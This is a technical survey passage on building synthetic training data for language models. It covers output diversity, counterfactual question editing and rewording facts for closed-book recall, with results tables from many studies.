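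*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another technique, *verbalized sampling*, which involves asking a model for several candidates with their probabilities and then drawing from that list. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as simply asking for many answers at once when generating answers to open-ended questions.

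Part of the repetition comes from the training that teaches models to follow instructions. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), in *BARE*, compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after that training. Across 500 generated newsgroup messages, the instruction-tuned version covered 14 of 20 topics, and the earlier *base* version covered 19. But the base version's output was sloppier, so they had a base model write first drafts and an instruction-tuned model correct them one by one.

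They tested this by fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 generated maths problems. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 21.8% of test problems. Training on data from the instruction-tuned Llama alone lowered this to 17.8%. When GPT-4o corrected the drafts, accuracy rose to 30.8% with drafts from an instruction-tuned model and 35.8% with drafts from a base model. Both cases used the same number of problems and the same correction step, so the five-point difference is good evidence that the variety of the drafts matters.

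The results on question answering were less consistent. On HotpotQA, the method improved accuracy by 18.4% over the standard pipeline when both models were the 8-billion-parameter Llama. With the 70-billion-parameter versions, accuracy improved only when GPT-4o did the correcting. The test had only 100 questions, so these differences could be partly due to chance.

Larger projects plan for variety when designing the dataset. In *LinkQA*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025) extracted points of knowledge from existing questions, linked related ones, and generated questions from different combinations. Further pre-training on the resulting 50 billion tokens raised Llama 3 8B's scores on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart by 11.51% on average, though that much extra data might well have helped even with less variety. The questions in *DESIGNER* (2025) were about twice as far from their nearest neighbours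 as those in comparable datasets. They were also much harder, so a model trained on them might improve because of either their variety or their difficulty.

Developers can also aim to match the variety of real questions instead of maximizing variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models' outputs can be too varied or too repetitive, depending on the model and dataset. Fine-tuning on more examples from the target data moved the outputs' variety towards the target's level in every experiment. A shop that has collected some real customer questions could therefore train the generator on most of them and keep a few to check whether the generated questions cover the same kinds.

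## Training on altered questions

Developers can also make new training questions by altering existing ones. A *counterfactual example* is a copy of an example, altered so that the right answer changes. *Counterfactual augmentation* adds such copies to the training set, usually alongside the originals.

The review quoted earlier reads: "My old kettle lasted nine years. This one leaked after two months, and the shop took three weeks to refund me." A model that always returns the first period of time in a passage correctly answers "nine years" to "How long did the old kettle last?" Replacing "old" with "new" changes the right answer to "two months", but the model still returns "nine years". Any rule that uses only the passage and the words the two questions share gives the same answer to both, so it gets one of them wrong. To answer both correctly, the model has to use the word that differs.

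An unrelated new question offers no such guarantee, because the first period of time may be the right answer there too. A reworded question doesn't help either, since its answer stays the same. And not every edit that changes the answer will do. If someone changes "nine years" to "six years" in the review and leaves the question alone, the first-period rule still works. (That edit is useful against a different fault, which is answering from memory instead of from the passage.)

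### Retrieve-Generate-Filter

Automatic edits to a question can easily produce nonsense. "Who is the captain of the Richmond Football Club?" could become "Who captained the club in 2050?", which has no answer. Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, avoid this by finding the new answer before writing the new question. Their method, Retrieve-Generate-Filter, has four steps:

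1. Give the original question to REALM, a system that searches Wikipedia and extracts an answer from each passage it finds. The right answer is Trent Cotchin, but the list also includes near misses, such as Jeff Hogg and Steve Morris. Keep the passages whose answers differ from the right one.
2. Have a T5 model write questions for each of these passages and answers. Jeff Hogg leads to "Who captained the team in 1994", and Steve Morris to a question about the captain of the reserve team.
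3. Apply a round-trip filter with six question-answering models, keeping a question if at least five of them give the intended answer.
4. Of the questions that remain, keep the one that differs from the original by the fewest words. For instance, "Who started the war between India and Pakistan" is only one word away from "Who won the war between India and Pakistan".

The third step, a filter, reduces the error rate only modestly. When the researchers checked samples by hand, 29.8% of the examples were wrong before filtering and 25.3% were wrong after it.

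They added one counterfactual for each of 90,000 training examples from Natural Questions. For comparison, they generated 90,000 questions about the original passages and 90,000 about random Wikipedia passages. The table gives exact-match scores for a T5 model that receives the passage with the question.

| Training data | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | BioASQ | AdversarialQA |
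|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 70.9 | 80.3 | 13.7 | 50.6 | 35.9 | 27.0 |
| + questions on the same passages | 70.8 | 67.7 | 10.8 | 42.7 | 30.6 | 19.4 |
| + questions on random passages | 71.1 | 74.3 | 12.9 | 45.5 | 32.6 | 23.3 |
| + counterfactuals | 70.2 | 79.9 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 42.9 | 28.9 |

The two comparison sets lowered the score on all five unfamiliar datasets, while the counterfactuals raised it on four and left the SQuAD score almost unchanged. All three additions were the same size and had similar error rates, so neither quantity nor correctness explains the difference. This is good evidence that it matters how the new questions relate to the old ones.

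The gains were also substantial when the model had to find its own passage. Exact match rose from 26.8 to 32.3 on TriviaQA and from 14.3 to 16.9 on SQuAD. In this setting the training pairs are closer to true minimal pairs, because the model sees only the question. When it also receives a passage, the original and the counterfactual differ in both question and passage, and the model can use either difference.

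Paranjape and colleagues tested whether the model had become less sensitive to small changes. They took the original questions it answered correctly and measured how often it also answered the altered versions correctly. This *pairwise consistency* rose by 1.2 points on AdversarialQA, 4.1 on the Quoref contrast set, and 4.2 on AmbigQA, which contains clarified versions of ambiguous questions. It rose by 12 to 13 points on pairs their own method had produced, but those pairs resemble the training data.

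Using two counterfactuals per original question worked about as well as using one, and three or more could hurt performance. The score on HotpotQA was 54.1 with two per original but 51.8 with four. The researchers suspect that wrong examples and the question-writer's habits build up as generated examples make up more of the training data.

Counterfactuals may be most useful where real examples are scarce. On BioASQ, a model trained on 1,000 real biomedical questions had an exact-match score of 23.7. Adding 1,000 counterfactuals raised this to 26.8, while adding 1,000 more real questions raised it to 25.8. By F1, adding real questions helped slightly more (45.9 compared with 44.6).

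### How complete edits remove a shortcut

Joshi and He use their linear model to explain why this can work. In the training data, the robust and spurious features both have the right answer, +1 or −1, as their mean, and least squares weights them equally. Now add an edited copy of every example, with the opposite answer. The editor moves the robust feature to match the new answer but leaves the spurious feature where it was:

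| Example | Right answer | Robust feature (mean) | Spurious feature (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Edited copy | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Original | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Edited copy | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The robust feature agrees with the answer in every row, but the spurious feature agrees in only half. Least squares therefore gives the spurious feature a weight of zero and the robust feature a weight of 1/2.

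The editor did not need to know what the spurious feature was. This is an advantage over pooling datasets, which may all share the same shortcut.

### How partial edits hide robust features

The result above assumes that the edits change every robust feature. Suppose instead that there are two robust features and the editors change only the first. The answer flips but the second feature doesn't change, so it matches the answer only half the time. It is then indistinguishable from a spurious feature in the training data and also gets a weight of zero.

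Altered questions can teach a model a shortcut if they are all edited the same way. Suppose workers reverse the answers to thousands of yes/no questions, always by inserting "not", so that "Did the old kettle last nine years?" becomes "Did the old kettle not last nine years?" The words "old" and "nine" then appear equally often with "yes" and "no". But a model can tell the two questions in each pair apart by looking for "not", so training does less to make it check which kettle or how many years.

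Let *a* be the edited features' share of the robust signal, measured by the squared length of the means (‖*μ*ᵣ₁‖² when ‖*μ*ᵣ‖² = 1). Joshi and He test the rules on data where the spurious feature is pure noise. They define a rule's error as the average squared difference between its output and that of the ideal robust rule. From these definitions,

error without edited examples = 1/6

error with partial edits = (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*))

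The two are equal at *a* = 1/2, so adding edited examples is worse than adding none when the edits cover less than half of the robust signal. Joshi and He put this break-even point at about 0.767, but their derivation leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features, which arises because both follow the right answer.

The same break-even point appears if one works out how often each rule is right:

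| Share of robust signal edited | Error | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No edited examples | 0.167 | 76% |
| 25% | 0.300 | 69% |
| 50% | 0.167 | 76% |
| 75% | 0.071 | 81% |
| 100% | 0 | 84% |

If the spurious relation reverses in use instead of vanishing, the rule trained without edits is right only half the time, and even the 25% edits are an improvement. Narrow edits are therefore more likely to help when the shortcut is likely to fail badly. The model also assumes that every original has an edited copy. With fewer copies, the unedited features stay partly correlated with the answer and so keep some of their weight.

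### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He then tried this with real text. For yes/no questions, they used edits that Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) collected for *More Bang for Your Buck*. Workers had changed up to four words of a BoolQ question to flip its answer. For example, "Will there be a season 4 of Da Vinci's Demons?" became "Was there a season 3 of Da Vinci's Demons?"

Joshi and He sorted the edits by type. *Lexical* edits replace a few words with others of the same part of speech, *resemantic* edits replace a short phrase, and the other types change a negation or a quantity, or insert words. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 9,427 examples, of which 683 were edits of a single type. The baseline used the same number of ordinary BoolQ examples. The table gives accuracy on test questions of each type.

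| Edits in training | Lexical | Negation | Resemantic | Quantity | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| Lexical | 77.4 | 64.3 | 80.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
| Negation | 63.2 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| Resemantic | 72.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 64.9 |

Training on negation edits lowered accuracy on lexical edits by 2.6 points and on resemantic edits by 2.2 points, which is consistent with the linear model. But these drops are about as large as the variation between training runs. Accuracy was above the baseline in ten of the twelve cases where a model was tested on a type of edit it hadn't been trained on. Training on lexical edits improved accuracy on every type, probably because lexical edits can change almost anything in a question.

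The harm was clearer on inference tasks, where edits made up half of a much smaller training set. Training on 700 originals and 700 insertion edits cut accuracy on negation edits from 69.3% to 55.0%, and on lexical edits from 75.2% to 67.8%. Both drops disappeared when Joshi and He used 7,000 examples, only 10% of them edits. The unedited examples seem to help the model keep using the other robust features.

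In the most direct test of variety, the training set stayed at 1,400 examples while types of edit were added one at a time. Accuracy on MNLI, an out-of-distribution inference dataset, rose as the number of types increased. Since the training set did not grow, this is clear evidence that varied edits help, though on inference rather than question answering.

Adding more edited examples doesn't necessarily add more types of edit. In natural language inference, training on edited examples worked better than training on the same number of ordinary ones only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. For yes/no questions, adding more edited BoolQ data lowered F1 on MultiRC, a reading test from a different source. Joshi and He suspect that the model overfitted to the few types of edit in the data.

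However, Khashabi and colleagues got the opposite result with the same edits. RoBERTa scored 76.5% on MultiRC after training on the edited collection, compared with 70.3% after training on about as many BoolQ questions. Their test had only 260 questions, and they reported accuracy instead of F1. It is unclear which result is the better guide.

Two other experiments support the case against narrow edits. Paranjape and colleagues trained one model only on counterfactuals about a different thing (another club, say) and another only on those that asked something different about the same thing. On the Quoref contrast set, pairwise consistency fell from 44.9 to 40.5 and 43.1, while the full mix raised it to 48.9. The single-type sets were smaller, with 52,000 counterfactuals instead of 90,000, but that can't explain why they did worse than no counterfactuals at all. (Each did help with the other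 type on pairs from their own method.)

The effect also depends on which part of the example is edited. An inference example has a premise and a hypothesis, which roughly correspond to a passage and a question. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), training on edited premises alone lowered accuracy on edited hypotheses from 59.5% to 50.1%. Training on edited premises and edited hypotheses together raised it to 67.8%.

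Narrow edits can also create new shortcuts. In the inference data, workers had often turned a sentence into a contradiction by adding a word like "not". The edited data therefore linked negation to contradiction more strongly than the original data did. On test examples where relying on that link gives the wrong answer, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

### Allowing larger and more varied edits

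Language models might do better if the problem is that people and simple programs make the same few edits. *CATFOOD* (Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych, 2023) used REALM to find a related passage for each SQuAD question, then prompted a language model to write a new question and answer about it. It added these to SQuAD and trained RoBERTa on the combined data. The table compares six such models with Retrieve-Generate-Filter. Similarity is the average embedding similarity between original and new questions, and gain is the improvement in exact match, averaged over six out-of-distribution datasets.

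| Question-writer | Examples added | Similarity to original | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-Generate-Filter | 87,000 | 0.56 | 2.9 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47,000 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Alpaca 13B | 50,000 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| GPT-JT | 45,000 | 0.48 | 3.6 |
| GPT-NeoxT | 44,000 | 0.45 | 4.2 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 66,000 | 0.41 | 2.9 |
| Flan-UL2 | 71,000 | 0.41 | 4.1 |

Every set of counterfactuals raised the average score, and the sets from four of the language models raised it more than Retrieve-Generate-Filter's did, with fewer examples. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute this to greater diversity, but more diverse sets did not consistently produce larger gains. LLaMA's and Alpaca's questions were equally far from the originals, yet the gain from LLaMA's was twice as large as the gain from Alpaca's. Flan-T5's questions were among the most varied, but they only tied with Retrieve-Generate-Filter's.

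Correctness could be part of the explanation, since in small samples fewer than 5% of the examples from LLaMA and Flan-UL2 were wrong, compared with about 20% from Retrieve-Generate-Filter. The study also has no comparison with an equal number of ordinary generated questions, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

Counterfactuals improved scores on the other datasets but made little difference on NewsQA, where the score was 42.2 without them and between 42.0 and 43.0 with them. The new passages all came from Wikipedia, and Shinoda and colleagues' Wikipedia questions hadn't helped on NewsQA either.

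Studies of other tasks show more clearly why an edit should sometimes be larger than the minimum. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a positive game review that begins "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast to play it" and ends with the writer eager to buy the game. An automatic minimal edit changes "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", but the review is still positive. The paper's method keeps the things the review mentions but lets a language model rewrite the rest, so its version ends by not recommending the game.

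Howard and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on sets of 8,173 examples, of which 2,203 were counterfactuals. On Amazon reviews, accuracy was 90.4% without counterfactuals, 90.0% and 91.0% with two kinds of automatic minimal edits, and 91.8% and 91.9% with two versions of looser edits. But edits can be too loose. Among the looser counterfactuals, those closer to their originals gave better results on Amazon and Twitter, and performance fell when edits no longer had to keep the original's subject matter.

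*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) produced more varied edits by showing GPT-3 words from retrieved text. Given a sentence saying that someone's taxes are $135, GPT-3 on its own wrote that they are not $135, but with retrieved words it wrote that they are probably over $135. Across the inference data, retrieval cut the number of negation edits from 1,400 to 691.

On HANS, a set of inference questions on which relying on shared words leads to wrong answers, accuracy was 68.2% after training without edits, 64.4% with GPT-3's own edits and 72.6% with the retrieval-based ones. About 40% of the retrieval-based examples had the wrong label, so their variety seems to have made up for many errors, though this may not hold for all question-answering models.

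### What an edited example costs

Editing a question is usually easier than writing one. Khashabi and colleagues paid about $0.20 for each edited BoolQ question, and estimate that a new one would typically cost $0.60. With *r* as the ratio of the two costs, a group of one new question and three edited ones costs 1 + 3*r* times as much as a new question. A budget for 1,500 new questions therefore buys

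4 × 1,500 / (1 + 3*r*) questions

If editing a question costs a third as much as writing a new one (*r* = 1/3), a budget for 1,500 new questions buys 3,000 when some of them are edits. Khashabi and colleagues estimate that spending the money this way improves results by about 10% on the BoolQ contrast set and 5% on MultiRC. They found edits worthwhile whenever *r* was 0.6 or less. At 0.6, the same budget buys over 2,100 questions.

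At *r* = 1, the budget covers 1,500 questions with either approach, and results were about the same on two of the three test sets. Edited questions were therefore roughly as useful as new ones, and their main benefit was the lower price. Joshi and He point out that another study, on inference data, found little difference in cost.

Language models have since made counterfactual examples very cheap to write. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) reports a cost of $77.83 for about 29,000 of them from GPT-4o, less than a third of a cent each. GPT-4o invented answers and wrote passages to support them, rather than making small edits, and it also did the checking. At that price, any human checking will account for most of the cost.

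### Newer language models

The benefit of counterfactuals may shrink as models improve. In Joshi and He's natural language inference experiments, training on counterfactuals raised BERT's out-of-distribution accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa had more pre-training and may already have learned the robust features that the edits were meant to teach.

In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) compared training sets of the same size, using somewhat newer models. They trained a small model to imitate a larger one on 16 to 256 examples. Each counterfactual set was half originals and half copies in which GPT-4o-mini had replaced the answer in the passage with another of the same type. The comparison sets contained only originals.

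Including counterfactuals in training on Natural Questions slightly raised average F1 on three unfamiliar datasets, from 57.1 to 57.8 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 53.4 to 54.5 for a T5 model. With only 16 examples, however, Qwen2.5 did slightly worse with counterfactuals on all three datasets.

Even these small gains may overstate the benefit of counterfactuals. The originals in both sets were those the larger model was least certain about, and in the paper's experiments, such examples made poor training data on their own. A comparison with randomly chosen originals would have been fairer.

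The effect was larger when the researchers swapped the answer in the test passages too, so that a model answering from memory would be wrong. Agreement with the swapped answer rose from 49.2 to 53.6 F1 for Qwen2.5. This is to be expected, since the training edits were of the same kind.

Results can also differ by language. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested models on counterfactuals written by people. On the inference task, training on model-written counterfactuals made models less robust in English but more robust in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. One possible reason is that pre-training covers English best, so models have less to learn from English counterfactuals.

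### Choosing and balancing edit types

Suppose a kitchen shop has 5,000 training questions about reviews and wants to add edited ones.

1. List what can change an answer. For the kettle questions, that includes the product, which of two products is meant, the event, the time, the quantity and whether the question is negated. An audit of the current model shows which of these it tends to ignore. *SALAD* (2025) describes an automatic version, which measures how far accuracy falls when each class of word changes and edits the classes that matter most.
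2. Edit both questions and passages. Changing "old" to "new" in the question tests whether the model reads the question. Changing "nine years" to "six years" in the review tests whether it reads the review. Swapping the order of the two kettles in the review breaks the habit of picking the first period of time, even though the answer stays the same.
3. Spread the edits over the types, and don't let the easiest one dominate. With 1,000 edits and five types, 200 of each is a sensible start. If negation is the easiest to write, cap it.
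4. Keep most of the training data ordinary. Joshi and He's worst results came from sets that were half edits, and the damage disappeared when edits made up 10%. One edited copy per original is a reasonable upper limit, since Paranjape and colleagues gained little from a second.
5. Look for new shortcuts in the edited questions. If 170 of the 200 yes/no questions containing "not" have the answer "no", the model can learn to answer "no" whenever it sees the word. Writing more "not" questions with the answer "yes" fixes this.
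6. Have people check a sample of the answers from each type.
7. Leave one type out, train on the rest, and test on the missing one. Compare the result with a model trained on the same number of ordinary questions. If the edited data does worse, the remaining types are too narrow, and more edits of the same types are unlikely to help.

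## Varying how facts are worded when models answer from memory

Edited questions can teach a model to read a passage more carefully, but a closed-book model answers without one. Training on a sentence that states a fact doesn't always enable the model to answer questions about it. A model may complete "My old kettle lasted" with "nine years" every time and still fail the question "How long did the old kettle last?" Varying the text that states the fact matters more here than varying the questions about it.

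### Invented biographies

Models trained on the web are poor subjects for studying this problem, because the web may contain the test question itself. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with one fact per sentence, drawing each sentence from about 50 templates. The experiment had three steps:

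1. Train a small language model from scratch on everyone's biographies, until it predicts the words that state the facts almost perfectly.
2. Fine-tune it on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?"
3. Ask the same questions about the other half. The model has read these people's biographies but has never seen a question about them.

The table gives accuracy on the other half.

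| Biographies of each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Adding French translations raised accuracy to about 40%, and replacing "she" or "he" with the person's full name also helped.

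The amount of training doesn't explain these differences. Each model trained for 80,000 steps, with 96 sequences of 512 tokens per step, or about 3.9 billion tokens in total. At 73 tokens per biography, that comes to about 540 readings per person, whether the model read one biography 540 times or five biographies 108 times each. A model over five times as large also failed, even though it read each biography 1,350 times.

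### Where the model stores a fact

A language model predicts each word from all the words before it. In a fixed-order biography, the employer comes after a birth date, a city, a university and a subject, a combination that belongs to only one person. The model can therefore predict "Meta Platforms" from those details without linking the employer to the name. A question supplies only the name, so the prediction fails. This also explains why over half of the correct answers in the 9.7% result were birth dates, which always came straight after the name.

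To check this explanation, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained models and fitted a simple classifier to identify a person's facts from the models' internal state at different points in a biography. For models trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. For models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, it identified all six facts almost perfectly before any of them had appeared. When they gave the models only a name, the classifier's accuracy closely tracked the models' accuracy on questions.

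Fine-tuning after pre-training did not fix the failure. The model could memorise the answers about the people in its fine-tuning data, but this did not teach it to link the other people's names to their facts. The failure persisted whether the researchers updated all the weights or only a small part of them. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training worked much better, giving 86.6% accuracy on the other half even with only one biography per person. But questions made up 80% of that training text, far more than in ordinary pre-training.

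Only some facts need to appear in several wordings. When the researchers added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though each of the original people still had only one biography. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books had no such effect. It seems that a model can learn to attach facts to names from texts about well-documented people, and then do the same for obscure people if the texts about them are similar.

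### Too much variety for a short training run

*Facts in Stats* studies the same problem in a much simpler artificial language. A fact is a pair of symbols, standing for, say, a name and an employer. A sentence template is a set of probabilities for generating filler symbols, with two slots for the fact. There are 100 facts and 10 templates, and diversity is the share of templates in which each fact appears during training, from 10% to 90%. Every fact appears about equally often at every level of diversity, so only the combinations of facts and templates change. The out-of-distribution test puts facts into templates they never appeared in during training.

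After about 3,000 training steps, models trained on data with intermediate diversity recalled the most facts. By 16,000 steps, those trained on high-diversity data had caught up. Models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates mostly never recovered, however long they trained. But when every template had its slots in the same positions, low diversity only delayed learning.

Early in training, the high-diversity models did badly even on combinations from their own training data, so they needed more training. But the low-diversity models were nearly perfect on combinations they had seen and failed only on new ones.

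To find the cause of the slowdown, the researchers copied individual parts of a successful high-diversity model into new models and froze those parts. The *unembedding layer*, which turns the model's final internal state into probabilities for the next symbol, affected speed the most. With a good unembedding layer, factual recall improved at the same pace at every level of diversity, so the slowdown comes from learning this layer.

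The low-diversity models needed both a good unembedding layer and either the successful model's embeddings, which represent the input symbols, or its attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier symbol. Retraining only the unembedding layer on varied data barely helped, much like the failed fine-tuning on biographies. In both cases, the earlier training hadn't produced an internal state from which the fact was easy to read.

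The step counts won't carry over to real language, since the filler vocabulary in the main experiments had just three symbols.

### Rewriting real documents

A company's manuals may state each fact only once. To vary the wording, a language model can rewrite the manuals in many ways, and another model can then continue training on the results. Yang, Band and colleagues tested this approach in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), using 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Llama 3 8B answered questions from memory less accurately after training on the originals than it did with no extra training. Training on repeated paraphrases of the documents helped, but the gains shrank quickly as more paraphrases were added.

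The EntiGraph method first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. It then prompts a language model to explain how the items in each pair and each group of three are related in that document. A document with *n* items has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three, so 20 items give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Each combination produces a different prompt, so the variety doesn't depend on the model generating new topics itself.

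Training on 455 million tokens of text generated by EntiGraph raised accuracy on four-choice questions from 39.5% to 56.2%. Letting the original model search the documents instead gave 60.4%, and doing both gave 62.6%. EntiGraph alone achieved about 80% of the gain from searching, but it took 350 tokens of new text for every original token. That is a lot of extra text for a company that can already search its documents, since adding EntiGraph to search raised accuracy by only about two points.

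Why does rewriting help if it adds no new information? Suppose one sentence connects A with B and another connects B with C. A model trained on the document may learn both connections but not the one between A and C, which EntiGraph's text spells out. A simple mathematical model of this process predicts that after *t* new texts,

accuracy ≈ *p* + *C* × (1 − Σ *μ*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ)ᵗ)

Here *p* is the share of connections that the document states, and *C* governs how many more follow from it. The other terms group those further connections by how easily they turn up. The share in group *k* is *μ*ₖ, and *a*ₖ is the chance that one new text fills in a given connection from that group. The easy connections appear early and the rest take much longer, so accuracy rises ever more slowly. It eventually levels off because rewriting cannot supply facts that the document doesn't imply.

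Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Instruct*, break documents into single facts before rewording them:

1. List the people, companies and other things that the document is about.
2. Extract every fact about each of them, searching again for any that the first pass missed.
3. Rewrite each fact so that it names its subject.
4. Remove duplicates.
5. Paraphrase each fact several times.
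6. Make each paraphrase the answer to a request, such as "Tell me a fact about" the subject.

The third step does what replacing pronouns with full names did in the biographies. The table shows closed-book scores for Llama 3.1 8B. The invented companies are the cleanest test, because the model can't have read about them before.

| Training text | Invented companies | Obscure Wikipedia facts | News questions needing several articles |
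|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 13.2 | 22.4 |
| Original documents | 4.2 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| 100 paraphrases of each document | 17.7 | 49.2 | 41.2 |
| EntiGraph | 53.5 | 73.4 | 50.6 |
| Knowledge-Instruct | 81.8 | 76.8 | 56.5 |

Part of Knowledge-Instruct's lead may come from its format, since its requests and answers resemble the test more than essays do. The methods also produced different amounts of text, so these scores don't isolate the effect of variety.

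### Rewriting against repetition at equal length

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, controlled for the amount of text by generating about four billion words with each rewriting method, and trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20,000 steps in every case. In their method, Active Reading, a language model suggests ways to study a particular document, such as putting its events on a timeline or drawing an analogy, and then carries out each suggestion.

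| Training text | Obscure Wikipedia facts | Facts from company filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 |

Training on paraphrases worked better than repeating the same text, and training on more substantial rewrites worked much better still. The gains from paraphrases soon levelled off as the amount of text grew, probably because there are only so many ways to say the same thing. Results from Active Reading were still improving at four billion words. On the Wikipedia questions, it nearly matched the 65.9 that the original model scored when given the right documents.

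Recall fell substantially when the researchers trained on 4 or 16 times as many documents. They recovered the lost accuracy by raising the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) and mixing in much more ordinary pre-training text. A method that works on one manual may therefore need different settings for a large collection of documents.

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* makes a similar comparison using 36 recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports. It rewrites the documents as blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions with answers, and matches the number of tokens about each document. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 100 training steps.

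| Training text | Stated facts | Inferences from the facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and rewritten versions | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Rewritten versions only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model in the last row never trained on the originals, yet it did best even on facts taken directly from them. The rewritten versions contained the answer phrases less often than the originals did, so the advantage didn't come simply from seeing the answers more often. Training on the originals still helped models reproduce exact wording. The benefit of rewriting was small for a one-billion-parameter model and grew with model size. It didn't depend on a strong model doing the rewriting, since the most useful versions came from gpt-oss-20B, the generator with the least knowledge of the subjects.

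Paraphrasing did help in some of the paper's other experiments, depending on the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update. With small batches, performance improved for about 20 exposures when the original was repeated, then fell sharply. With nine paraphrases, performance kept improving for about 40 exposures. Larger batches also prevented this collapse because they contained more unrelated text, and by a batch size of 256 the originals worked about as well as the paraphrases.

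This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 short sequences and found large gains from rewording, while Chang and colleagues (2024) used batches of 2,048 longer sequences and found that paraphrases made factual learning worse.

Paraphrasing may also help partly because it avoids exact repetition. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts the input text differently each time, so the model never trains on the same input twice. Even without paraphrases, this worked better than ordinary training on four tests of newly learned knowledge. Combining corruption with paraphrases worked best, so new wordings seem to help beyond avoiding repetition.

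Developers already use rewriting on a large scale. According to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025), the developers of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, rephrased knowledge-rich text up to twice so that they could repeat it less. Rewriting can be worth the extra computation. *RePro* (2025) counted the computation used for rewriting in the training total and still found that rephrasing low-quality web text worked better than training for longer on the originals.

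### Facts learned in another language

Varied wording in one language does little for questions in a language with a different script. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on two languages and added 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared in varied documents 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted

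accuracy in English = *α* + *β*₁ × English exposures + *β*₂ × Arabic exposures

and took 100 × *β*₂/*β*₁ as the value of an Arabic exposure relative to an English one. They did the same for questions in Arabic and averaged the two results. If a hundred English exposures raised accuracy in English by 20 points and a hundred Arabic ones raised it by 1 point, the relative value would be 5%.

The actual figure was 0.9% for a model with 360 million parameters, so it took about 110 exposures in one language to match one in the other. The figure was 5.9% for a model with seven billion parameters and 1.9% for a small model trained on English and Russian.

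Facts can fail to transfer between languages even when grammar and culture are the same. Gaber and colleagues made a second copy of English that was identical except that every token had a new ID number. Facts didn't transfer between the two copies (−2.6%, which is zero apart from noise), and a larger model did no better. When they forced matching tokens to share half of their embedding, transfer rose to 82.7%.

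Real languages don't have matching tokens, so the researchers used a dictionary to replace each Arabic word with an English one, keeping the Arabic word order. This raised the figure from 0.9% to 12.6% for Arabic, and the same method raised it from 1.9% to 23.3% for Russian. The shared tokens had to have the same meaning, since spelling Arabic in Latin letters gave −0.3% and shuffling the dictionary gave only 3.0%. Even with the dictionary method, most of the value of a foreign exposure is lost. The method also makes Arabic text about 30% longer in tokens.

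French probably helped with the invented biographies partly because it shares an alphabet with English, and the names of people, companies and many cities look the same in both languages. A shop with Arabic-speaking customers would be much safer including Arabic versions of its product facts in the training text than adding more English wordings.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can afford 7.3 million tokens of new text, enough for 100,000 biographies of 73 tokens. Each biography contains six facts. The budget could cover 100,000 people once, or fewer people in more ways. Applying Allen-Zhu and Li's accuracy figures gives a rough idea of how many facts the model could recall:

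| How the developer spends the budget | Facts covered | Accuracy | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people, one biography each | 600,000 | 9.7% | 58,000 |
| 20,000 people, five wordings in the same order | 120,000 | 41% | 49,000 |
| 20,000 people, one wording in five orders | 120,000 | 70% | 84,000 |
| 20,000 people, five wordings, each shuffled | 120,000 | 96.6% | 116,000 |
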